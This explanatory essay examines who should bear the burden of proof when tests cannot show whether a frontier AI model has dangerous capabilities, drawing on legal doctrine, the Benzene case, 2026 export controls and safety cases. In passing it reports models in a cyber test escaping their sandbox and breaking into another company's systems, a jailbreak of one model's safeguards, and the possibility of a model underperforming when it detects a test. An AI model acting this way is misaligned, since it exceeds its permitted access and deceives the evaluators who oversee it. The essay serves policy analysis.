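# Burden of proof and rebuttable presumptions when AI capability is uncertain

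## What a burden of proof decides when tests are inconclusive

A burden of proof determines who must prove a disputed point, and so who loses when nobody can. Courts have used such rules for centuries, and the same problem now arises in regulating artificial intelligence. Developers test their most advanced systems, called frontier models, for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as giving a novice material help in making a biological weapon. The results are often inconclusive, and somebody still has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

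Developers wrote many of the rules that now govern this decision. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the safety frameworks that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published. These frameworks name capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which extra duties or safeguards begin. California, New York and the European Union have started to require documents of this kind, according to Anthropic's (2026) post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A threshold determines what follows once a model has reached it, but not what to do while nobody can tell whether it has. A burden of proof is one way to decide that.

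### What the tests can show

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has a dangerous capability at a stated level. The cheapest method in the Frontier Model Forum's survey compares a new model with an older one on benchmarks, which are standard question sets. Testers may also identify a bottleneck, a step that experts think stops most would-be attackers, and check whether the model gets people past it. The most expensive method is a simulation in which novices work through a long, harmless stand-in for the attack, some with the model and some without. Researchers then measure the uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than they would without it.

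Sometimes a test gives a clear positive result because the model does the dangerous thing, or something so close to it that nobody disputes the point. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Carter Musheno recounts the episode in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The break-in is enough to show that the models can attack a real network, even without a benchmark score.

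A clear negative finding usually comes from comparing one model with another. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research because the model scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, and the company had already judged that Mythos 5 fell short too. This inference is good, but it depends entirely on the judgement about Mythos 5.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's biological threshold CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026 the company reported its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 against this threshold. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, where testers had set 0.80 as the mark of a notable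 ability. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22. But when testers had it design DNA fragments that would evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten, and Anthropic doubts that the grading of this task reflects what would work in a laboratory. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold and that it is difficult to say so with full confidence.

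### Why doubt is common at the frontier

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly finds no strong evidence in the published tests that language models enable amateurs to build bioweapons, and attributes this largely to how little the tests reveal.

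Tests are inconclusive partly because knowing how to do something differs from being able to do it. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, 153 participants did multistage work in a real laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether they finished. These results are compatible because the first study tested written plans and the second tested laboratory work. But the laboratory trial used models from the middle of 2025, and Anthropic complains that such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are. A reassuring result for older models is therefore weak evidence about newer ones.

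Nobody can run the decisive experiment, since it would mean building a weapon. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that partial evidence therefore tends to lead to the conclusion that a model has not crossed a threshold for weapons development, even if everyone involved is honest. A developer needs evidence covering nearly the whole chain from design to use to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but need only point to one missing or uncertain link to conclude that it has not.

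Much then depends on the opinions of a few experts. Three rated the help Mythos 5.1 gave on chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third scored it 0 out of 4, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations overall. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's finding on its higher biological threshold but thought evaluations of this depth would not be enough for more powerful models.

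It is also unclear what result would count as crossing the line. When Mythos 5.2 followed in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted that the model had not reached the higher threshold but asked what kind of number would have. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will decide. There is also little time to work this out for each model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one outside biosecurity assessment: access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, preliminary findings on 30 October, a final report on 13 November and public release four days later.

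Cyber capability is easier to judge than biological capability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says the relevant threshold was better defined for cyber than it would be for biology. Testers can also run a model on a practice network and observe what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the safety report published with a model, could therefore be fairly specific. It reports that two of the models found vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but did not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks in testing. Even so, a failed attempt leaves doubt about whether elicitation was adequate, meaning whether testers got the model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises caution with negative results from simulations, because the limits may lie in the experiment rather than the model.

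### Two errors, and the law's vocabulary for them

When tests are inconclusive, a decision-maker can make two kinds of error. A miss is treating a model as lacking a dangerous capability that it has, which may give anyone with an account access to advice on weapons. A false alarm is treating a model as having a dangerous capability that it lacks, which may deny a vaccine researcher a useful tool. Juries make the same kinds of error when they acquit a guilty person or convict an innocent one. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often send more models for further testing than strictly need it, because a missed capability does more damage than an unnecessary test. This is sensible for tests, whose burden is small compared with a catastrophe, but the same reasoning does not necessarily hold for restrictions, which can be much more burdensome.

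Lawyers use the term "burden of proof" to describe who bears these risks. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* quotes Black's Law Dictionary, which defines the burden partly by which litigant loses when the answer is "simply too difficult to find". The term covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a point, regardless of who must finally persuade the decision-maker. For example, a defendant who pleads self-defence must usually point to some evidence of an attack before the jury will consider the plea. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the question stays open. If a customer sues a garage over a ruined engine and the judge cannot tell whose fault it was, the customer loses.

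The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. EBSCO's *Burden of proof* gives the usual range, from a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) in civil cases to proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal ones. Evidence that a man probably struck his neighbour may be enough to win the neighbour damages but too weak to convict the man of assault. Changing the standard can matter as much as shifting the burden, because a regulator can show that danger is more likely than not far more easily than it can prove danger beyond a reasonable doubt.

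A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as true once another is shown, unless the affected party disproves it. For example, courts commonly presume that a letter with the right address and postage arrived, unless the addressee proves that it did not. Lawyers have called the presumption the "slipperiest member of the family of legal terms" after burden of proof, as an article from the State Bar of Michigan notes. According to the article, a presumption requires the opponent at least to produce evidence. Anyone drafting a presumption about AI models has to decide whether the opponent must also persuade, since a developer can produce some contrary evidence far more easily than it can win the argument.

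A fixed rule is a legal classification that follows from a fact and that nobody can rebut. For example, a seventeen-year-old cannot vote in a US presidential election, however well she understands the candidates.

In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic resolved doubt in opposite directions at two neighbouring thresholds. It could not tell whether the model had reached CB-1, so it conservatively treated the model as having that capability. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Here Anthropic concluded, despite remaining doubt, that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, among other failings. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, calling it "a much less clear judgment than for previous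 models". There may be good reasons for treating the two thresholds differently, but they concern who should bear the risk of error, which virology scores cannot determine.

### Capability, harm and duty

Before assigning a burden of proof, we have to say what the party bearing it must prove. Three separate questions are easily confused in arguments about AI risk: whether a model has a capability, whether it would cause harm, and what its developer should then be required to do.

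SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Refusals make harm less likely, but they do not show that the model lacks the ability to help, and someone who bypassed them might still be able to use that ability.

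Harm also depends on who is using the model. CSIS describes how money, equipment, materials and training bring an actor closer to the point where a harmful outcome becomes feasible, and a model may bring them closer still. A model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it doesn't supply centrifuges. The same ability may make an outcome feasible for a state laboratory while a novice remains far from achieving it, so the claim that a model is dangerous is incomplete unless it specifies the user and the outcome.

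The duty does not always follow from the other two. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 but still restricted access to its dual-use biology abilities. Some of the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum surveys call for a second assessment, with safeguards in place, before the developer decides whether to deploy the model, so a clear positive does not by itself rule out deployment. A critic who says nobody has proved a model dangerous might therefore mean that nobody has shown the ability, that nobody has shown a likely victim, or that the proposed restriction is out of proportion to either, and each complaint calls for different evidence.

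### Model M

Suppose a developer trains Model M using 2×10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a total known as the model's training compute. Testers then give M a dangerous task, and it fails in all 60 attempts. How much capability these failures rule out depends on statistics and on how hard the testers tried.

These facts lead to different decisions under four positions on the burden of proof. People who think regulators must first prove danger would leave M unrestricted, because a regulator cannot prove danger from sixty failures. People who think developers must prove the capability is absent would hold M back until its developer convinced the decision-maker that the failures reflect a real inability. Under a presumption based on training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, M would be presumed to have the capability from the outset, and its developer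 could offer the sixty failures in rebuttal. People who want safeguards whenever a capability cannot be ruled out would allow M's release with safeguards, unless the sixty failures were enough to rule the capability out.

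## The view that regulators must first prove a model is dangerous

On this view, anyone may build and release an AI model unless the government can show good reason to stop them. The regulator bears the burden of persuasion, so a model whose tests are inconclusive stays on the market. People who hold this view can accept that some models may be dangerous, but they deny that uncertainty about the danger is enough to justify a restriction.

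### Why freedom should be the default

The policy analyst Adam Thierer gave the best-known statement of this position in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). He argues that experiments with new technologies should generally be "permitted by default" and continue unless somebody can make a "compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. If problems appear, society can deal with them later, for example through lawsuits. This explicitly puts the burden of proof on a technology's critics. Thierer doesn't quantify the standard of proof, but "compelling" suggests a fairly high one, which a critic would not meet by showing only that a model might help a terrorist.

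One argument for this view is that speculative harms have no limit. Suppose a developer shows that its model cannot help a novice grow a virus. A critic can then ask whether it would help a trained chemist, or whether next year's software might draw out an ability that this year's did not. Each question is reasonable, but there is always another, and a developer who must answer them all never releases anything. Thierer adds that if we base policy on the worst cases, the best cases never happen. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom an unreleased model would have helped.

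In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think forecasts of AI catastrophe are such beliefs, since forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory to work from. In their view, a government that wants to coerce developers would need a better justification than an average of experts' guesses.

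Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) fits this position less closely. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, but they would let regulators take some action without first proving harm. They favour policies that make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Thierer's default and their scepticism about forecasts both count against a licensing regime, but Thierer disagrees with them about how much else the government may do.

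Another argument against approval rules is that they favour incumbents. A licence application costs a company with a thousand customers about as much as it costs one with a hundred million, so it burdens the larger company far less. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that limiting who may build advanced models would concentrate the market and leave society dependent on a few systems. This argument is weaker when a rule covers only developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, since those developers can afford the legal costs.

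The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that if the White House vets models before release, it can hold up developers' revenue to extract concessions. These may begin as sensible safety measures and end as demands about what a model is allowed to say. Requiring officials to prove that a model is dangerous would limit this power, because they would have to give a reason that a court could check.

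### What the Supreme Court required in the Benzene case

The US Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, is a prominent example of judges placing this burden on a safety regulator. Benzene is a liquid found in petrol and used to make rubber and other chemicals. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm) and wanted to lower the limit to 1 ppm.

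OSHA had good evidence that benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but very little about exposures at or below 10 ppm. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected. The three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm, but they had probably also worked with other suspect chemicals, and the study found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. Dow's researchers concluded that this did not prove benzene was the cause, and OSHA replied that it could not rule benzene out.

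OSHA filled the gap by presuming that no level of a known carcinogen was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. It therefore asked the public only whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. An industry witness calculated that the change would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected his estimate, partly because it had already assumed that no exposure was safe. OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million in capital spending and up to $205 million in first-year running costs, and would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

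Five of the nine Justices voted against the rule, though they did not agree on a single opinion. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them on this point, held that the law required OSHA to find that a workplace was unsafe before tightening the limit. He distinguished "safe" from "risk-free", since few people consider driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to find that existing exposures posed a "significant risk" of material harm, which the new limit could reduce, before deciding how strict the limit should be.

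Stevens wrote that OSHA had the burden of showing, on substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was at least more likely than not to present a significant risk. This passage offers the best support for the view that regulators must prove danger first, but only two other Justices joined it. Justice Powell did not, though the Environmental Law Reporter notes that he too thought OSHA had failed to meet its burden. Justice Rehnquist voted against the agency because he thought Congress had given it too little guidance. Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, said the plurality had ignored the plain meaning of the law.

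The test involves two probabilities, and it is easy to confuse them. One is the chance of harm that makes a risk significant. Stevens gave two illustrations:

- If the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant.
- If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

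These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left it to the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. The other probability is how confident the agency must be that the risk is that large, and Stevens required more than 50%. A regulator applying the same test to AI would only have to show that a model probably creates a significant chance of a pandemic, which is much easier than showing that the model will probably cause one.

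OSHA had objected that such a burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens disagreed, writing that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". The agency did not need to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty. Where the science was unsettled, it could make conservative assumptions and risk overprotecting workers, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. It could also require air monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, and use the results to tighten the limit later.

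An AI regulator could use some of this leeway. It might assume, for example, that determined attackers will get more out of a model than testers did in a week, if enough reputable researchers think so. But OSHA could also extrapolate from decades of illness among highly exposed workers, and a regulator judging a new model has no comparable record of disasters. It would have to argue from test scores, and experts disagree about how to interpret them.

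The decision also interprets only one statute, so it doesn't prevent Congress from assigning the burden of proof differently for AI. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes required opponents of a rule on a toxic substance to prove that the substance was safe. He took the absence of such a requirement in OSHA's statute as a sign that the agency bore the normal burden.

### When publishing a model might be speech

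Free-speech law could provide a firmer basis for requiring regulators to prove danger first, because Congress cannot repeal the First Amendment by passing a statute. A prior restraint is a government measure that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required film censors to prove that a film was unprotected and to obtain a prompt ruling from a judge. If releasing a model is speech, a regulator that wants to prevent the release would start with the burden of proof.

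It is unclear whether releasing a model is speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. It relies partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program that US arms-export rules covered. A district court agreed with him that the licensing rules restrained his speech, but on appeal the Ninth Circuit did not extend First Amendment protection to object code, the version of a program that machines run. Weights are more like object code than like a research paper, since nobody reads them to find out what the developer thinks. The case does not bind other courts.

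Mark and Scher think a scheme for approving models before release would probably survive a challenge, provided it gave developers procedural safeguards. They think a scheme that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The developer of Model M might therefore have strong protection for a paper on how it trained the model, but little or none for the model itself.

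Others see more constitutional risk. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. That seems prudent, since a single adverse ruling could invalidate a regime that lacks them.

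### The evidence dilemma

The main objection to demanding proof first is that the demand can prevent anyone from gathering it. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They recall that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for better evidence. They also argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They propose that regulation first aim to gather evidence, through measures such as registering models and having outsiders assess them.

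The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change faster than good evidence about their effects arrives. Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The 2026 edition still treats this as a central difficulty for policymakers.

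On this view, Model M remains unrestricted after its sixty failed attempts. If the regulator has no power to demand another attempt or run its own tests, it may never be able to prove that M is dangerous. The developer knows far more about M than the regulator does, and has little reason to look for evidence that would lead to a restriction.

People who think regulators must first prove danger can reply that investigating a model is different from restricting it. A regulator can require a developer to run tests and hand over the results. This gives the developer a burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion with the regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor's support for incident reporting fits this arrangement, as does the monitoring that Justice Stevens allowed in the Benzene case.

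OSHA later faced the same distinction over dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to a Justice Department brief, the government found too little evidence that lower exposure limits would reduce a significant risk. The medical experts still unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health, partly so that someone could eventually estimate the true risk.

This reply works well for harms that build up gradually. Benzene makes workers ill one at a time, so monitoring can reveal a mistake while there is still time to protect most of them. The reply works much less well if a pandemic would be the first clear sign that a model can help someone start one. For such harms, a regulator needs either tests that give warning or permission to act on weaker proof. The Benzene plurality was willing to let OSHA err towards overprotection, which suggests that a regulator can bear the burden of proof and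 still be allowed to act on weaker proof.

### June 2026: a restriction without a stated burden

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told officials to design classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models", a term that the order leaves undefined, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, but ten days later the government made a developer seek a licence for two AI models.

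On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier. It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that officials feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. But he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in the News Times (2026). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The rule he cited concerns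 users from a defined set of countries, but he restricted access for all foreign nationals.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' conflicting accounts of the evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

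Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down.

Even if Sacks is right about the facts, they don't settle whether Commerce should have acted. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how much the model adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a strong reply if the test is added danger. If any serious safeguard failure is enough, the comparison is irrelevant, but the same rule should then apply to other companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the government had imposed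 no similar controls on GPT-5.5. Commerce might have had classified evidence that distinguished the two models, but it could have published its standard without revealing that evidence.

The legal tool helps explain why Lutnick could say so little. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment normally required for a new regulation. In July its export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reports. By contrast, OSHA explained its benzene rule in 184 printed pages and still lost in court. It is also doubtful that Commerce had the authority to act at all, because export rules cover the release of technology, and someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. A lawsuit filed on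 23 June challenged the order partly on this ground.

Commerce began to relax the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos again. He referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", presumably the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, and found that appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing the risks "now presented" by the models, and Anthropic restored access by the next day. The word "now" implies a change, but he did not publicly say what had changed or how safe the models had to be.

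In practice, Anthropic carried the burden of persuasion, because its models stayed off until Commerce was satisfied. But it had no published account of what it needed to prove. It might have had to show that Fable lacked a dangerous cyber capability, that Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, or that foreign intelligence officers could not obtain accounts. A company could prove one of these claims without getting any closer to proving the others.

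The action also affected developers that received no order. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic, and that the voluntary programme had become voluntary "in name only". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. When a company complies with an informal request, a court also has no formal decision to review.

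The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Tech Policy Press has suggested a compromise: officials would keep the test questions secret but publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. This would clarify which models are covered, but the government would still have to decide what evidence justifies a restriction.

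Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a clear statutory process grounded in technical facts. The R Street Institute objected that officials could use export controls against any inconvenient company, "with no requirement to demonstrate actual harm". People who want stricter regulation also have reason to object. If Fable was dangerous on 12 June, the public has no way to check that it was safe on 1 July. If it was not dangerous, a false alarm deprived users of it for more than two weeks, and Commerce has published nothing that would help it avoid the same mistake with the next model.

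## The view that developers must prove a capability is absent

On this view, a model stays restricted until its developer shows that it lacks a dangerous capability, so inconclusive tests count against release. Advocates of this view want regulators to say in advance what a developer has to show, which the Commerce Department did not do in June 2026.

### Why the burden should fall on whoever creates the risk

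The simplest argument for this view is fairness. A developer chooses to build a model and keeps the profit if it sells. If the model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the people who fall ill won't be the developer's customers. It seems unfair to expose them to that risk until a regulator can prove it exists, particularly when the developer is far better placed to investigate.

Advocates also argue that the tests reveal little. If regulators must prove danger, a model may be released because it is harmless or because a careless test missed the danger. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) therefore argues that developers should offer more than an absence of clear evidence of danger. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had eroded seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely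 each time. Feynman thought those safe returns were "no guarantee" about the next flight, because nobody fully understood the erosion. Similarly, a model's clean record is weak evidence of safety if nobody understands why it has caused no harm.

Under their proposal, regulators would choose categories of risk and set a maximum for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. Their illustrative maximum for a major biological-weapons threat is 1 in 100,000. They don't say whether this applies to each year or to a model's whole lifetime, which matters a lot if people use the model for a decade. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar regime. It recommends setting the limits some way below the point where harm becomes intolerable, because estimates of both ability and risk are so uncertain.

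Thierer would let the courts handle many of these problems once they appear. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains why lawsuits are not enough. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so damages beyond that amount give it no extra reason to prevent a catastrophe. A developer facing a ruinous claim might even take bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. Liability can also discourage a company from investigating its own models, since a plaintiff may use the findings against it.

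Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and must empower independent parties to check their work. This is weaker than requiring developers to prove that a capability is absent. A developer that searched diligently, took sensible precautions and remained unsure might well meet Ramakrishnan's requirements without showing that its model lacks the capability.

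### Precedents in other industries

Regulators in several dangerous industries already put the burden of proof on the company. In the US, the designer of a nuclear reactor must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years, as Wasil and colleagues note. An aircraft maker must show that a new design meets safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, and nobody has comparable data for the parts of a neural network.

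The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has a provision titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must generally register it and supply safety data. For most substances this is only a burden of production, because authorities that want to restrict a registered substance must still show that its risk is unacceptable. But to use a substance listed as especially hazardous, a company must apply for permission and justify the use.

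Drug approval is closer to what advocates want for AI. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a medicine, killing more than a hundred people. No law required the company to test it for safety. Officials could seize the stock only because the company called it an "elixir", which falsely implied it contained alcohol. From 1938, manufacturers had to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

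That default nearly let thalidomide onto the US market. When a company applied to sell the sedative in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed approval by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. Meanwhile, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about ten thousand children, nearly all in other countries. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it ended automatic approval, so a drug now stays off the market if the FDA does nothing.

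This protection delayed patients' access to new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, but the law probably explains only part of the drop, because output also fell in Britain. By the late 1980s the FDA typically took more than two years to review a new drug, and AIDS activists protested at its headquarters to demand faster access. The agency now aims to finish a standard review within ten months of accepting an application, but the clinical trials that come first usually take years.

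Strict review can also still approve products that it should reject. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its outside experts, who doubted that it worked, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug.

A ten-month review would be very long for AI. A review that began when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 would run until April 2027, and Anthropic had already released two successors by November. Reviewers could work faster, but they would have less evidence than the FDA, which can see what a drug does to volunteers. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and weighs its benefits to those patients against its side effects. A general-purpose model has no defined list of uses, so a regulator would struggle to say which benefits justify which risks.

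### How a safety case works

A developer that must persuade a regulator can organise its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation often use this method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces it to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics of the older, rule-based approach thought a company could follow every design rule without asking whether the whole system was safe.

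A safety case starts with an objective, which states how safe the system must be. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. The developer also states the scope, meaning which model the case covers, who can use it and under what conditions. It then breaks the objective into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. An independent reviewer examines the case before a board or regulator makes the decision. Everyone initially assumes that the system is unsafe, so the decision goes against the developer if its argument is unconvincing.

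The developer has to argue about outcomes. Even if it used the best tests available, it must explain why passing them means the model is safe enough. This makes gaps in the reasoning easier to find. But critics say safety cases give false assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

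A developer can argue that its model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. It can also concede that the model has the ability and argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. Only an inability argument shows that a dangerous capability is absent, and the older industries rarely have to make a similar argument. A reactor core can melt, for example, and its designer must show that it almost certainly won't. The precedents therefore support a duty to prove acceptable risk better than they support a duty to prove absence.

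### An inability argument for Model M

Suppose Model M's developer claims that M cannot significantly help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon, however hard that person tries to get help. The developer would need to defend the statistics of M's 60 failures, as well as several claims that no number of attempts can establish.

The developer would have to show that the task is a good proxy for the real threat. It could ask weapons experts to map the steps from design to use, and show that M failed at a step no attacker can avoid. This argument doesn't hold if there is another route, or if the test measures the wrong kind of help. Sixty failures to complete a long protocol alone reveal little about whether M could tell a novice why his cell culture keeps dying.

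The developer would also need to show that its tests brought out M's full ability. Raman and colleagues recommend giving testers a version that needs no jailbreak, and letting them add tools or further training that a determined user might add. The developer could report all of this and pay an outside team to try to beat its result. Even then, someone might discover a better prompt a month later. M might also detect the test and perform below its ability. In principle, researchers could look inside the model for an ability that it does not display, but Wasil and colleagues judged in 2024 that such methods could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Evidence about training might help more. If the developer could show that it had removed nearly all detailed virology from M's training data, M's failures on the tests would be less surprising and more convincing as evidence that it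 lacks the capability.

Finally, the result has to hold after later changes to M. Buhl and colleagues' example includes a buffer for a year of expected progress in prompting and supporting software, and for further training with roughly a tenth of the original compute, which for M would be 2×10^24 operations. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. This is reasonable if M runs on the developer's own servers, but a developer that has published M's weights cannot take the model back when the case expires. The size of the buffer is also a forecast and could be wrong.

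A reviewer who is 90% confident in each of the three claims, and treats them as independent, can be only about 73% confident that the whole argument holds (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). To be 95% confident in the whole argument, she would need to be about 98% confident in each claim. If one of the claims is false, M may still lack the capability, but its developer would not have proved this.

### Whether anyone can prove a negative

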